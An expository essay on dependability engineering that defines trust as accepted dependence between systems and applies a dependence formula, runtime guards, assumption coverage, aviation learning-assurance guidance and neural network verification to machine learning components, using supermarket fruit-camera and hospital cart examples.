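# Trust as accepted dependence between systems, and what it means for machine learning components

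## What it means for one system to trust another

Dependable computing is the branch of engineering that studies how computer systems fail and how to keep their failures rare and mild. Almost every system relies on others. A cash machine relies on a network and an autopilot relies on its sensors, so if the network or the sensors fail, the cash machine or the autopilot can fail too. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines this reliance precisely. The dependence of system A on system B is the extent to which B's dependability affects A's, and trust is accepted dependence. Trust in this sense involves no feelings, so an engineer can ask whether a thermostat trusts its thermometer and expect a definite answer. These definitions matter for machine learning because engineers now build systems around parts they cannot fully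 verify, and they have to decide how much the systems should depend on those parts.

The terms took more than twenty years to settle. In 1980 a technical committee of the IEEE Computer Society and a working group of the International Federation for Information Processing set up a joint committee on "Fundamental Concepts and Terminology". Seven position papers followed in 1982, and in 1985 Laprie, a French specialist in fault tolerance, published a synthesis. A 1992 book he edited gave the terms in five languages and classified deliberate attacks alongside accidents. The 2004 paper lists dependence and trust among its new contributions. An earlier report by three of its four authors, Avižienis, Laprie and Randell's *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, defines dependability without them.

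### Faults, errors and failures

In this vocabulary, a system is anything that interacts with other things, whether hardware, software, people or the physical world. Its components are systems too, and the analyst stops subdividing them when their internal structure is no longer of interest. A system's service is its behaviour as its user perceives it. The user is another system, human or otherwise, that receives the service. For example, the users of a supermarket till are the cashier and the customer, its service is a correct bill, and one of its components is a small program that adds up the prices.

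Sommerville, Dewsbury and colleagues (2004), in *Dependability and Trust in Organisational and Domestic Computer Systems*, explain fault, error and failure using a programming mistake in which a running sum starts at 1 instead of 0. Suppose the till's software has this mistake in a line that runs only when a cashier resumes an interrupted sale. The wrong line is a fault. It may have no effect for weeks, and engineers call it dormant during that time. When a cashier resumes a sale, the line runs and the till's memory holds a 1 instead of a 0. That wrong internal state is an error. If the customer then pays a penny too much, that departure from correct service is a failure. If the cashier cancels the sale first, the error disappears and no failure occurs.

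Failures spread through a chain of systems. The wrong sum from the adding program is a fault for the till, where it produces an error and perhaps a wrong bill. The wrong bill is then a fault for the shop's accounts. The chain has no obvious beginning, since one can always ask why the programmer slipped. The definition of a fault allows for this by calling it the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, which lets the investigator decide how far back to look. The earlier report by Avižienis and colleagues explicitly describes the concept as a way to stop the regress.

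The scheme covers people as well as machines, but Sommerville and colleagues conclude that its three terms do not carry over to people. They describe an air traffic controller who puts two aircraft on a collision course and has a reliable method for separating them in good time. If the method one day does not work, it is unclear whether the failure occurred when the courses first crossed or when the aircraft were not separated. Nobody can inspect the controller's brain for the wrong state, and a search for the fault could go back to childhood. They allow that a single view of people and machines may be worth its drawbacks where training is heavy and procedures are tight.

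### When a system counts as dependable

Avižienis and colleagues give two definitions of dependability. The original is "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted", which requires somebody to have grounds for the trust. The alternative allows for the fact that systems can fail and usually do. It defines a dependable system as one that can keep its failures from becoming "more frequent or more severe than is acceptable". For example, a till that overcharges by a penny in one sale out of ten thousand has failed, but few shopkeepers would replace it. A system whose failures exceed the acceptable limit has suffered what they call a dependability failure, which is judged on its record over a period rather than on a single error.

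One definition requires grounds for confidence and the other requires performance, and a system can satisfy either alone. A new till that will never go wrong, but that nobody has tested or examined, meets the performance standard while giving its owner no grounds for confidence. Owners of most equipment gain those grounds over time, but the difference between the definitions becomes important when grounds are hard to obtain.

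The 2004 paper is inconsistent about the "or" in the alternative definition. At one point it reads "more frequent and more severe". Taken literally, that would excuse a machine that kills its user once in ten years, if one failure in ten years is an acceptable rate. The intended word is plainly "or", which appears in the paper's fuller discussion later and in *Dependability and its Threats*, the slides in which three of the paper's authors, Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, presented the scheme. The earlier report also counted outages that last too long, and it specified that failures must be acceptable "to the user(s)". The 2004 wording omits the user and leaves open whose acceptance counts.

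Dependability under either definition includes availability (the till is ready when the cashier needs it), reliability (it keeps giving correct service), safety (it does not cause catastrophes), integrity (nobody alters it improperly) and maintainability (someone can repair and modify it). Security adds confidentiality. No system has any of these properties absolutely, so the authors treat them all as matters of probability.

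### Degrees of dependence

The more a system depends on a component, the more dependable that component has to be. The dependence of A on B is the extent to which A's dependability "is (or would be)" affected by B's. The definition includes "would be" because A can depend heavily on B even if B has never failed.

Dependence ranges from total, where any failure of B makes A fail, to none, where B cannot make A fail. A till that prints whatever its adding program returns depends on that program totally, because every wrong sum produces a wrong bill. The till does not depend on the advertising screen on its back, because the bills stay correct even if the screen freezes or goes dark. Most components lie somewhere in between. The till depends on its barcode reader much more for some kinds of failure than for others. If the reader stops working, the cashier types in the number and the sale continues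 more slowly, but if it silently reports the wrong product, the customer pays the wrong price.

Programmers already had a simpler notion of dependence. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) described a relation called "uses" or "depends upon" that arranges programs in levels, so that a designer can remove the upper levels and still have a working product. Parnas (1979) then defined it explicitly, saying that program A uses program B if correct execution of B may be necessary for A to complete the task in its specification. He warned that if an operating system's scheduler stores its data through the file system, no scheduling is possible until the file system is present and working, and that enough careless choices of this kind produce a system in which nothing runs until everything runs. Writers on fault tolerance later extended the relation from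 programs to services. *Distributed Systems*, a set of university lecture slides, uses this later form, in which a component depends on another if the correctness of its behaviour depends on the correctness of the other's.

This relation either holds or does not. By Parnas's test the till uses the adding program and it uses the barcode reader, and there the analysis ends, although one of them can be out of order all afternoon without much harm. Avižienis and colleagues put the difference down to correctness, which has no degrees. Dependability does have degrees, so dependence can take a range of values, and in principle one can put a number on it. (They also admit that the field had not yet agreed on how to measure dependability.)

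Correctness is also narrower than dependability. It means agreement with a specification, and Parnas assumes that every program has one that states exactly what the program should do. Dependability also covers cases where the specification was wrong. If the shop changes its discount rules and nobody updates the specification, the adding program is still correct, but the bills are wrong. The yes-or-no relation is still useful for listing the components that could harm a system, but it doesn't help in deciding which of them to worry about.

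### Trust, and whether a component deserves it

Trust is dependence plus a judgment, made by A or someone acting for A, that the level of dependence is acceptable. Avižienis and colleagues accept several forms of this judgment. It can be explicit, as when a supermarket signs a contract that states how often its tills may break down. It can be implicit, or even "unthinking", since the shop's owner has probably never thought about the adding program. It can also be unwilling, because A has no alternative. Sommerville and colleagues, for example, describe staff who work with an organisation's computer system every day and have no authority to replace it, whatever its flaws.

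To the extent that A trusts B, A need not provide means of tolerating B's failures. The paper therefore measures A's trust in B by the extent to which A lacks such means. For example, a till that recomputes each total with a second program, and calls the cashier when the two disagree, trusts its adding program less than a till that prints the total unchecked. This measure does not depend on what the designers say about their attitude. If a component's wrong output passes unchecked into the bill, the system trusts that component, even if the team describes it as untrusted in every document.

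Missing protection indicates trust only where one system depends on another. The till has no protection against a frozen advertising screen, but it would be odd to conclude that it places great trust in the screen, because it doesn't depend on it. A more serious problem is that the measure doesn't distinguish acceptance from neglect. One designer leaves out the second adding program after studying a mathematical proof that the first is right, and another leaves it out because the idea never came up. By this measure, both tills show the same trust. Calling the oversight a judgment stretches the word, as the authors concede with the term "unthinking". The stretched definition is still useful because the customer is exposed to the same wrong sum in both shops. If only deliberate acceptance counted as trust, the second designer's oversight would be left out of the analysis.

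A component's trustworthiness is how well it deserves trust, which is distinct from how much trust a system places in it. The term is used loosely. The 2004 paper treats trustworthiness and dependability as essentially equivalent goals, and Sommerville and colleagues call a system trustworthy if it has the potential to be trusted, whether or not its users trust it. (In computer security, a "trusted" part is one whose failure could break the security policy, whether or not it deserves trust.) Trust can exceed trustworthiness or fall short of it. The till with the penny fault places complete trust in an adding program that does not quite merit it. By contrast, Sommerville and colleagues report that many people in 2004 were reluctant to use online banking, although its technical safeguards were, if anything, stronger than those of traditional banking, and that customers preferred banks whose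 names they knew.

Trustworthiness also depends on what the system is used for. An adding program that is wrong by a penny once in ten thousand sales is good enough for a grocery store. The same program might not be good enough for a machine that calculates radiation doses.

### Learned components and assurance

Suppose the supermarket now installs a camera that recognises loose fruit, so that cashiers no longer have to key in a code. The developers collect many labelled photographs, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical model until its answers mostly match the labels. The recogniser is a learned component, which means that its behaviour comes from training on examples. No programmer writes rules for telling a lemon from a lime. Anyone can print the very large set of numbers that training produces, but they won't find a rule such as "limes are green"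 written there.

Ordinary verification is of little use here. An engineer checks the adding program against its specification by reading the code, testing each branch, and perhaps proving that the result is always the sum of the inputs. A specification for the camera would have to define what a lime looks like in every light and through every kind of plastic bag, and even if someone wrote it, there would be no written design to compare with it. Specifications are even harder to write for some learned components, such as large language models, which produce text and now also operate other software. They do office tasks for which the standard of correctness is often no better than "I know it when I see it", as Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) put it in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*.

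The missing design matters for assurance, which *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) defines as justified confidence that a system has the dependability attributes that apply to it. In practice, assurance consists of the evidence and argument behind a claim about how rarely the system will fail, and this is what "justifiably" refers to in the original definition of dependability. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that learned components are hard to assure because developers arrive at them experimentally, from examples, and the result is too opaque to give the understanding that assurance needs. In the 2025 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby write that engineers can assure traditional software because they know exactly how it works, but have to regard machine learning components as untrusted black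 boxes because they lack that knowledge. In their view, testing is not enough, because one also has to know how a system fails and why it has the properties that matter.

Faults in traditional software can also be hard to locate exactly. Avižienis and colleagues observe that most of the faults left in large programs appear only under rare combinations of circumstances and can be very hard to reproduce. But once someone finds the line that starts the sum at 1, they can correct it and explain why the bills will now be right. When the camera mistakes a lime for a lemon, the failure is obvious, but the fault might be a shortage of photographs taken in dim light, a choice in the training procedure, or nothing that anyone can identify. This difficulty is similar to the one Sommerville and colleagues found with the air traffic controller.

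### What to do when a component is not good enough

When a component B falls short of what A requires, Avižienis and colleagues suggest making B more dependable, reducing A's dependence on B, or adding ways to tolerate B's failures. For the fruit camera, the developers could retrain it on better photographs. The shop could put barcode stickers on most of its fruit and use the camera for only a few kinds. Or it could use the camera for all its fruit and have the cashier confirm each guess before the price goes on the bill.

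The authors do not draw a firm line between reducing dependence and tolerating failures. By their own definition, tolerance reduces dependence, since a till that catches the camera's mistakes is less affected by them. The two can be usefully distinguished by what A requires of B. With the stickers, the shop requires less of the camera. With the confirmation step, it requires as much as before but prepares for wrong answers. Both lower the till's trust in the camera. Better training leaves that trust unchanged and is meant to make the camera reliable enough to justify it.

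The remedies apply when there is "reason to believe" that B's dependability will be insufficient. That condition suits a component with a known weakness, but with a learned component there is often no good reason to believe either that its dependability is insufficient or that it is sufficient. On a strict reading, no remedy would then apply. Under the original definition of dependability, however, trust must be justifiable, so a component fails if there are no grounds for trusting it. Anyone who improves the component must therefore also show that it can now be trusted. After the new photographs and the second round of training, the camera may well be better, but the shop needs to know whether it is now good enough, and there is still no written design from which to judge that.

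## Measuring how much one system depends on another

How good the retrained camera needs to be depends on how its mistakes affect the checkout, so the shop has to work out that effect before it can judge whether the camera is good enough. Avižienis and colleagues treat dependence as measurable but do not give a formula. The formula below is a reconstruction that follows their definition closely and is simple enough to work through by hand.

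### A formula for dependence

Call each occasion on which system A uses component B a demand. At the checkout, one item of loose fruit is one demand. Let p be the chance that B fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let a1 be the chance that A fails on a demand where B fails, and a0 the chance that A fails on a demand where B works. Since B either fails or works,

P(A fails) = a1 × p + a0 × (1 − p) = a0 + (a1 − a0) × p

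The dependence of A on B is a1 − a0, the amount by which a failure of B raises the chance that A fails. If every failure of B makes A fail, a1 is 1 and the dependence is close to 1, which is total dependence. If B's failures make no difference to A, a1 equals a0 and the dependence is zero. The measure does not include the failure probability p, which fits the words "or would be" in the 2004 definition.

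The shop's records alone can give the wrong values for a1 and a0. A power cut stops both the till and its advertising screen, so in the records the till fails far more often when the screen has failed, even though the screen cannot harm the till. To find the dependence, an engineer has to ask what would happen to the till if only the screen failed.

In reliability theory, this quantity is called Birnbaum's measure, after the mathematician who proposed it in 1969. Rausand's textbook slides, *Component Importance*, describe it as the rate at which a system's reliability changes as one component's reliability changes and the others stay the same. If the components fail independently, the relation is a straight line, so the rate is the system's reliability with the component working minus its reliability with the component failed. In the notation above, that is (1 − a0) − (1 − a1), or a1 − a0.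 Birnbaum's measure is also the probability that the rest of the system is in a state where this component decides the outcome.

Rausand distinguishes this measure from a component's improvement potential, which is what the system would gain if the component became perfect. The improvement potential is the dependence multiplied by the component's failure probability, or (a1 − a0) × p. For example, the till depends totally on its adding program, but if the program almost never fails, improving it would gain little.

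Rausand also warns that Birnbaum's definition does not work unless components fail independently. The equation for P(A fails) still holds without independence, because it only adds up two cases. But using it to predict the effect of a better B can give wrong results, since the prediction assumes that a1 and a0 stay the same while p changes.

### The three remedies in numbers

Suppose that the camera misidentifies one item in a thousand, so p is 0.001. The cashier looks at each guess before the price goes on the bill and catches 99% of the wrong ones. The cashier is acting as a guard, a component that checks another's behaviour during operation and overrides it when the check fails. A guard's coverage is the probability that it works, given that the failure it exists to catch has occurred. Coverage here is 99%, so a1 is 0.01. Suppose also that when the camera is right, the price is still wrong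 once in ten million items, perhaps because someone entered an old price. That makes a0 0.0000001, and

P(A fails) = 0.0000001 + (0.01 − 0.0000001) × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

The checkout charges a wrong price for about one item in 100,000, and about 99% of those errors start with the camera. If the owner wants no more than one in a million, each of the three remedies has a target:

| Remedy | Quantity | Now | Needed |
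|---|---|---|---|
| Make the camera more dependable | Failure probability p | 0.001 | about 0.00009 |
| Tolerate more of its failures | Coverage of the cashier's check | 99% | about 99.91% |
| Require less of it | Share of items it identifies | 100% | about 9% |

All three changes are the same elevenfold reduction, because the formula multiplies the quantities. Coverage rises by less than one percentage point, but the cashier then misses 9 of every 10,000 wrong guesses instead of 100. The 9% figure assumes that the shop puts barcode stickers on the rest of its fruit, that stickered items go wrong only once in ten million, and that the items left to the camera are no harder to recognise than average. The shop can use the camera on more than 9% if it keeps it for the fruit the camera recognises best.

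The shop can also combine the remedies. If it halves the camera's failure probability and uses the camera on half the items, coverage has to rise only to 99.64%. None of these changes affects a0, so even with a perfect camera the checkout would fail once in ten million items. An owner who wanted one failure in a hundred million would have to lower a0.

### How a guard moves trust

Without the cashier's check, every wrong guess becomes a wrong price, and the checkout's dependence on the camera is close to 1. The check reduces it to about 0.01. The checkout's trust in the camera falls by the same factor if trust is measured, as Avižienis and colleagues do, by the lack of means to tolerate failures. But the checkout now also relies on the cashier, specifically on how often the cashier notices the camera's wrong guesses. The cashier's performance on the other 999 items in a thousand, which the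 camera identifies correctly, does not affect coverage.

The formula also gives the checkout's dependence on the cashier, which is only 0.001 because a lapse matters only when the camera has made a mistake. By this measure the cashier is less important than the camera, but the two have the same improvement potential, because making either one perfect would eliminate the same wrong prices. Rausand shows that improvement potentials are equal for any two independent components that back each other up.

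Coverage is hard to measure just by watching, because misses are rare. In 100,000 items the camera makes about 100 mistakes and the cashier misses about one of them, so months of records might contain only a few misses. Engineers therefore often cause faults deliberately, a method called fault injection. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) sets out how to combine coverage measured this way with information about how often faults occur. At the checkout, the manager could make the screen show wrong guesses on purpose and count how many the cashier corrects.

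The planted mistakes have to resemble the real ones. Suppose the cashier catches 99.9% of obvious mistakes, such as a banana labelled as a melon, but only 90% of mistakes between fruits that look alike. If the manager picks wrong labels at random and one in a hundred is a lookalike, the measured coverage is 99.8%. But the camera mostly confuses lookalikes. If they make up 80% of its mistakes, the real coverage is about 92%, and wrong labels get past the cashier about forty times as often as in the test. Avižienis and colleagues discuss this problem in general terms, and also use the word "coverage" for how well the situations in an analysis represent the ones a system will meet in use.

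Improving the camera can also lower the guard's coverage. In a million items, the original camera makes 1,000 mistakes and the cashier misses 10 of them. Suppose retraining removes 900 of the camera's mistakes, all obvious ones that the cashier would have caught. The camera now fails a tenth as often, but the cashier still misses the same 10 of the remaining 100 mistakes. Coverage has dropped from 99% to 90%, and customers pay the wrong price as often as before. The formula still gives the right total if someone measures a1 again after the retraining, but an owner who assumed that a1 would stay at 0.01 would have expected a tenfold improvement.

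### Safety and continuity of service

The calculation so far counts only one kind of failure, a wrong price. Dependability has several attributes, and A can depend on B heavily for one and lightly for another, so each attribute needs its own a1 and a0.

Suppose a hospital uses an unmanned cart to deliver medicines. A learned component steers the cart and chooses a dangerous path on one trip in a thousand. A guard cuts the motor in 99% of those cases, and in the rest the cart hits something. For safety, the dependence on the steering is about 0.01, because 1% of steering failures lead to a collision. For continuity of service, it is close to 1, because any steering failure prevents the delivery, whether the cart stops in a corridor or crashes.

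The guard also makes mistakes. If it stops the cart on two in every thousand trips where the steering was fine, deliveries fail on about three trips in a thousand, compared with one in a thousand without the guard. The guard therefore makes the cart safer but deliveries less reliable. Avižienis and colleagues give safety and availability as an example of conflicting attributes that designers have to trade off. A guard avoids much of this conflict if something else can take over after it intervenes. The cashier who rejects a guess can key in the right code and continue the sale, but the cart has nobody on board to take over when the guard stops it.

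Designers sometimes make separate assumptions for safety and availability. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, describes PADRE, a railway automation system in which pairs of computers back each other up. For safety, its designers set a time limit on messages but do not assume the network will meet it. For availability, they make the stronger assumption that the network will eventually keep to the limit. If it never does, the trains may stand still, but the safety argument does not depend on that assumption.

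### Trust in particular properties

One can divide up what B does in the same way. *Intrusion-Tolerant Middleware* (Veríssimo, Neves and colleagues, 2004) defines trust as the reliance of one component on some properties of another. Veríssimo, Neves and colleagues worked on MAFTIA, a European project to design systems that keep working after attackers have broken into parts of them. *Intrusion-Resilient Middleware Design and Validation* (Verissimo, Correia and colleagues) later restated the idea in the terms of the 2004 taxonomy, defining trust as accepted dependence on a set of properties and trustworthiness as how well the component meets them. Verissimo, Correia and colleagues point out that the properties A relies on may differ from those B has, in kind as well as in degree.

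When an analysis lists "the camera" as a single item, it is easy to overlook differences in the kind of dependence. The checkout might rely on the camera to name the fruit correctly, to answer within a second, or to show a blank when it cannot identify the fruit. A recogniser that always displays its best guess lacks the last property, and lowering its error rate would not add it.

The distinction also changes how often the checkout charges a wrong price. Suppose the camera still fails on one item in a thousand, but nine out of ten of those failures are now blanks. The cashier sees a blank and keys in the code, so the price is almost always right. Only one item in 10,000 gets a wrong name, and the cashier still catches 99% of those errors. The checkout then charges a wrong price about 1.1 times in a million, which nearly meets the owner's target. In the formula, each way of failing has its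 own probability and its own a1, and the contributions add up.

The MAFTIA designers wanted a few components to have strong properties in a system where most machines could behave in any way. One was a small card that held secret keys. The designers assumed that attackers could not get inside it, and they considered separately how good that assumption was. They relied on the card only to the extent that breaking into it would take effort out of proportion to the consequences.

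Veríssimo and colleagues measure trust in such a component by the probability that it fails only in the ways the designers assumed. This probability rises as the component gets better, whereas the 2004 paper's measure of trust rises as the system around the component has less protection. In the taxonomy's terms, the probability is closer to trustworthiness. A designer needs both measures because, according to Veríssimo and colleagues, the trust placed in a component should match its trustworthiness. They also admit that nobody at the time could put accurate figures on it.

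### When the assumptions are wrong

Any figure for a design rests on assumptions about how its parts fail. Powell calls the probability that such an assumption is true in reality its assumption coverage, an idea he introduced in 1992. If X stands for all the assumptions behind a design, then

P(system behaves correctly) = P(it does so, given X) × P(X) + ε

The last term, ε, is the chance that the system behaves correctly even though X is false. The designers have no argument for that case, so they cannot count on it. Powell concludes that assumption coverage sets an upper limit on dependability. More precisely, it limits the dependability that the design argument can justify, since the system may still behave correctly by chance. If the assumptions behind the checkout's figures hold for only 99.99% of items, the designers cannot use those figures to claim fewer than one failure in 10,000,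 however good the camera and the cashier are.

Powell's main example is a group of computers that do the same job so that the group keeps working if some fail. If designers assume that a failed computer simply stops, which engineers call a crash, two computers are enough to tolerate one failure. If a failed computer might do anything, including sending contradictory messages to the others, the designers need four. This weaker assumption has a coverage of 100% because it rules nothing out, but it requires more hardware, which can also fail.

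Powell models ten-hour missions using computers that run for five years on average before failing. A single computer fails on about 2,300 missions in ten million. If 99% of failures are crashes, a pair designed to tolerate one crash fails on about 46. Adding a third computer to tolerate a second crash raises the number to about 68, because each extra machine can also fail in a way the design doesn't handle. Four computers designed to tolerate one failure of any kind fail on about 3. But if 99.99% of failures are crashes, the pair fails on about 1 and becomes the better choice. Designers therefore need a reasonable estimate of the assumption's coverage, the share of failures that are crashes, to tell which design is safer.

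Avižienis and colleagues include this in their account of why protection fails. The protective mechanism may itself contain faults, or the designers may have protected against the wrong failures, because components fail in unexpected ways or fail together when the designers expected them to fail separately. Designers often have little basis for assuming how a learned component will fail, because it has no written design to consult.

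### What a single number leaves out

The formula counts all failures of A equally, however severe they are. Rushby explains in *Logic and Epistemology* that aircraft regulators set stricter limits for worse failures. They require a failure that could prevent safe flight and landing to have a probability below one in a billion per hour, but allow lesser failures up to one in a thousand per hour. A guard with 99% coverage might miss mainly trivial failures or mainly the worst ones. At the checkout, organic and ordinary apples look the same but can differ a good deal in price, so the mistakes the cashier misses could well be the expensive ones. Calculating a separate dependence for each level of severity would fix this, although the worst failures are usually the rarest and the hardest to measure.

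The failure probability p is also an average over a particular mix of demands. Suppose the camera misidentifies 2 items in 10,000 in daylight and 162 in 10,000 under the evening lights. If the shop sells 5% of its fruit in the evening, p is 0.001. If it then extends its opening hours and the evening share rises to 20%, p more than triples, although the camera hasn't changed. The cashier's coverage may change too, since people get tired in the evening.

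Finally, B usually depends on other things. If a component C can affect A only through B, then A's dependence on C is B's dependence on C times A's dependence on B. Suppose the camera gets half the items wrong when the lamp over the counter fails. Its dependence on the lamp is about 0.5, and the checkout's dependence on the camera is 0.01, so the checkout's dependence on the lamp would be about 0.005 if the lamp affected only the camera. But the cashier looks at the fruit under the same lamp. If the cashier misses half of the camera's mistakes in the dark, the checkout charges the wrong price for a quarter of the items, which is fifty times higher than 0.005.

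## The case for making the learned component itself dependable

The basic argument for the first remedy is that when a system cannot do its job without a learned component, engineers have to make that component good enough and show that it is. The unmanned cart's guard prevented most collisions, but it does little to get the hospital's medicines delivered. The cart has no second way to steer, so only better steering can reduce the deliveries lost to steering failures.

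Another argument is that many guards contain learned components. Bloomfield and Rushby, who favour guards, concede that it is difficult to build a guard for a self-driving car without using machine learning to perceive other vehicles. In that case, somebody still has to assure a learned component.

### The trustworthiness perspective

Bloomfield and Rushby, who criticize this approach, call it the trustworthiness perspective. Its proponents claim assurance for the learned components themselves, based on careful training, internal guardrails and automated examination. Bloomfield and Rushby chose the name to distinguish it from their own approach, the dependability perspective, which surrounds learned components with guards. They admit that the terminology is awkward, since dependability engineers treat "trustworthiness" and "dependability" as synonyms, while AI researchers tend to use "trustworthiness"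 for the means of achieving and assuring safety.

People disagree about how much "credit" an assurance argument should take for the learned component's own good behaviour. Positions range from full credit to none. Bloomfield and Rushby work near the no-credit end but think both perspectives have merit when people apply them well.

The checkout example shows how much this credit matters. An engineer who gives the fruit camera no credit has to allow for a wrong guess on every item, so p is 1. Because the cashier catches 99% of wrong guesses, the engineer can promise only that at most about one price in a hundred will be wrong. To meet the owner's target of one in a million, the cashier could miss at most one wrong guess in a million, which no one checking fruit all day could promise. If the engineer can justify claiming that the camera errs only once in a thousand items, the cashier may miss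 about one wrong guess in 1,100. Even a modest claim about the component therefore raises the guard's allowable miss rate by a factor of about a thousand.

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can justify strong claims of this kind for an opaque component. They also complain that advocates of the trustworthiness perspective often fail to assess realistically what harm a failure could do and how confident they need to be that it will not happen. Engineers and regulators have given the most developed answer to this criticism by writing down what a developer should do and what evidence each step should produce.

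### Learning assurance, step by step

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its version learning assurance. In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA defines this as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component has to meet its requirements at a stated level of performance. It also has to generalise to inputs that were not in its training data and be robust, which means it keeps working when conditions vary.

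*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York, sets out a similar method that combines a process with reusable patterns for the safety argument. AMLAS covers components that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and do not learn afterwards. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a component that detects pedestrians for a car's emergency brake. According to that paper, the process has six stages, which run in parallel with development, and yields 34 pieces of safety evidence.

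Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests. *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops machine learning for aircraft, describes a W instead. The extra peak in the middle is a check on the learning process before the trained model is installed in the product. For the supermarket's fruit camera, the steps would go roughly as follows.

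**Requirements.** With the present cashier, the camera can give about 9 wrong names in 100,000 items and still meet the owner's target of one wrong price in a million. That limit becomes its performance requirement. The developers add robustness requirements, such as giving the same answer when a lamp is slightly dimmer. They also write down the conditions in which the camera has to work (its operational design domain), including the kinds of fruit, the lighting and the plastic bags. In a paper for an Asia-Pacific aviation conference, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities also ask what the system should not be used for.

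The photographs partly determine how the component behaves, as a written design does for ordinary software, so the developers set requirements for them too. The labels must be correct, and the collection must represent the operational design domain. A team that took all its photographs by day would not know how much worse the camera performs under the evening lights.

**Training.** The developers choose a type of model and a training procedure, and they record the settings so that someone else could repeat the work. They divide the photographs into three sets, train on one, use another to compare versions of the camera, and hold back the third. They then evaluate the learning process, for instance by checking whether repeated training runs give similar results.

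To verify the camera, the developers test the installed model as well as the one they trained, because the till's hardware may store the model's numbers less precisely. People who did not build the camera check the data and the results. They measure the error rate on photographs held back from training, because a camera can do well on its training photographs by memorising them. For a required error rate of 9 in 100,000, they need more than 30,000 of these held-back photographs, even if the camera gets every one right. They also examine the difficult cases separately. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, high accuracy alone does not satisfy aviation certification, because engineers also have to establish a model's limits and identify the situations in which its confidence drops.

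**Monitoring in use.** The camera may become less accurate if the shop starts to sell a new variety of lime or the lens gets dirty. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written largely within the US Department of Defense, concludes that any declaration of assurance must depend on activities that maintain it, such as rechecking the system at intervals or after certain events. The cashier's corrections would give the camera's developers a steady record of its mistakes.

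A careful team would do much of this anyway. Learning assurance adds a record that an outsider can examine at each step, which gives the shop grounds for its trust. But the record mostly covers how the developers made the camera. It does not explain why the camera classifies a particular fruit as a lime, which is the kind of understanding that Bloomfield and Rushby want.

Engineers who broadly accept the process have also found gaps in it. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) reports the criticism that developers can verify some of EASA's objectives only by experiment and cannot verify others at all. EASA partly agrees. Its concept paper warns that current technology may not be able to meet some of the objectives, and includes separate measures for the risk that remains after learning assurance when nobody can open the "black box" far enough.

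### Where the standards stand

The limits on that credit are clearest in the applications EASA will approve. Aviation engineers give each item of aircraft software or hardware an assurance level, from A for the most critical down to E. For components trained on labelled examples, EASA will at first reject any application with learned items at level A or B. For components trained without labels, it will accept only level D. It also forbids developers to lower the level of any item inside a learned part of the system. EASA set these restrictions because experience is still limited and developers do not yet have accepted ways to meet the hardest objectives at the highest levels.

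On Bloomfield and Rushby's rough scale, level C corresponds to about one failure in a million and level D to about one in a thousand, whereas failures that could destroy an airliner have to be rarer than one in a billion. So the regulator that has done most to develop learning assurance does not yet rely on it for the functions where failure would be worst.

None of this is binding yet. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to bring aviation into line with the EU's AI Act. The public comment period closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also took comments until 12 August on a new draft of the concept paper. The draft extends the guidance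 to reinforcement learning, where a component learns by trial and error, and to systems that operate with no person present.

The industry's own standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, set up a joint committee on machine learning in 2019. The committee released a draft of its main standard, ED-324 (ARP6983 in SAE's numbering), for open consultation in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) then expected to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with supporting reports on use cases and reinforcement learning due in mid-2027.

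The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a type of document that the organisation can issue before its members agree on a full international standard.

### Proving what a network will do

Testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. In neural network verification, an engineer describes a set of inputs, usually infinite, and a property the outputs should have, and a program tries to prove that every input in the set gives an output with that property.

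A very small network for the hospital cart is enough to show the method. Its inputs are the free space on the left and on the right, in metres, and d is the left distance minus the right distance. The network computes two intermediate values and an output y:

h1 = max(0, d)

h2 = max(0, d − 1)

y = 2 × h1 − h2

The cart steers left if y is positive. The engineer wants to prove that it steers left whenever there are 3 to 6 metres free on the left and at most 1 metre on the right.

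The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest values each quantity can take and uses them in the next step. The difference d is at least 3 − 1 = 2 and at most 6 − 0 = 6, so h1 lies between 2 and 6, and h2 between 1 and 5. The lowest possible y seems to be 2 × 2 − 5 = −1, so the proof fails.

But y can never actually be −1. That would require h1 to be at its lowest, with d equal to 2, and h2 to be at its highest, with d equal to 6. Interval bounds forget that the two values depend on the same d. One solution is to split the inputs into smaller sets and bound each separately:

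| Quantity | Left 3 to 6 m | Left 3 to 4 m | Left 4 to 6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 2 to 6 | 2 to 4 | 3 to 6 |
| h1 | 2 to 6 | 2 to 4 | 3 to 6 |
| h2 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 3 | 2 to 5 |
| y | −1 to 11 | 1 to 7 | 1 to 10 |

The two halves cover every case, and y is at least 1 in both, so the property holds. Apart from rounding errors in the arithmetic, interval bounds never prove a false property, though they can fail to prove a true one.

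Another solution is to carry formulas forward instead of numbers. Here h1 and h2 are always above zero, so h1 equals d, h2 equals d − 1, and y equals d + 1, which is at least 3. This proves the property in one pass. The method gets harder when the program cannot determine in advance whether an intermediate value will be zero or positive, since each such value doubles the number of possible formulas. With 300 such values, there are more than 10^90 possible formulas.

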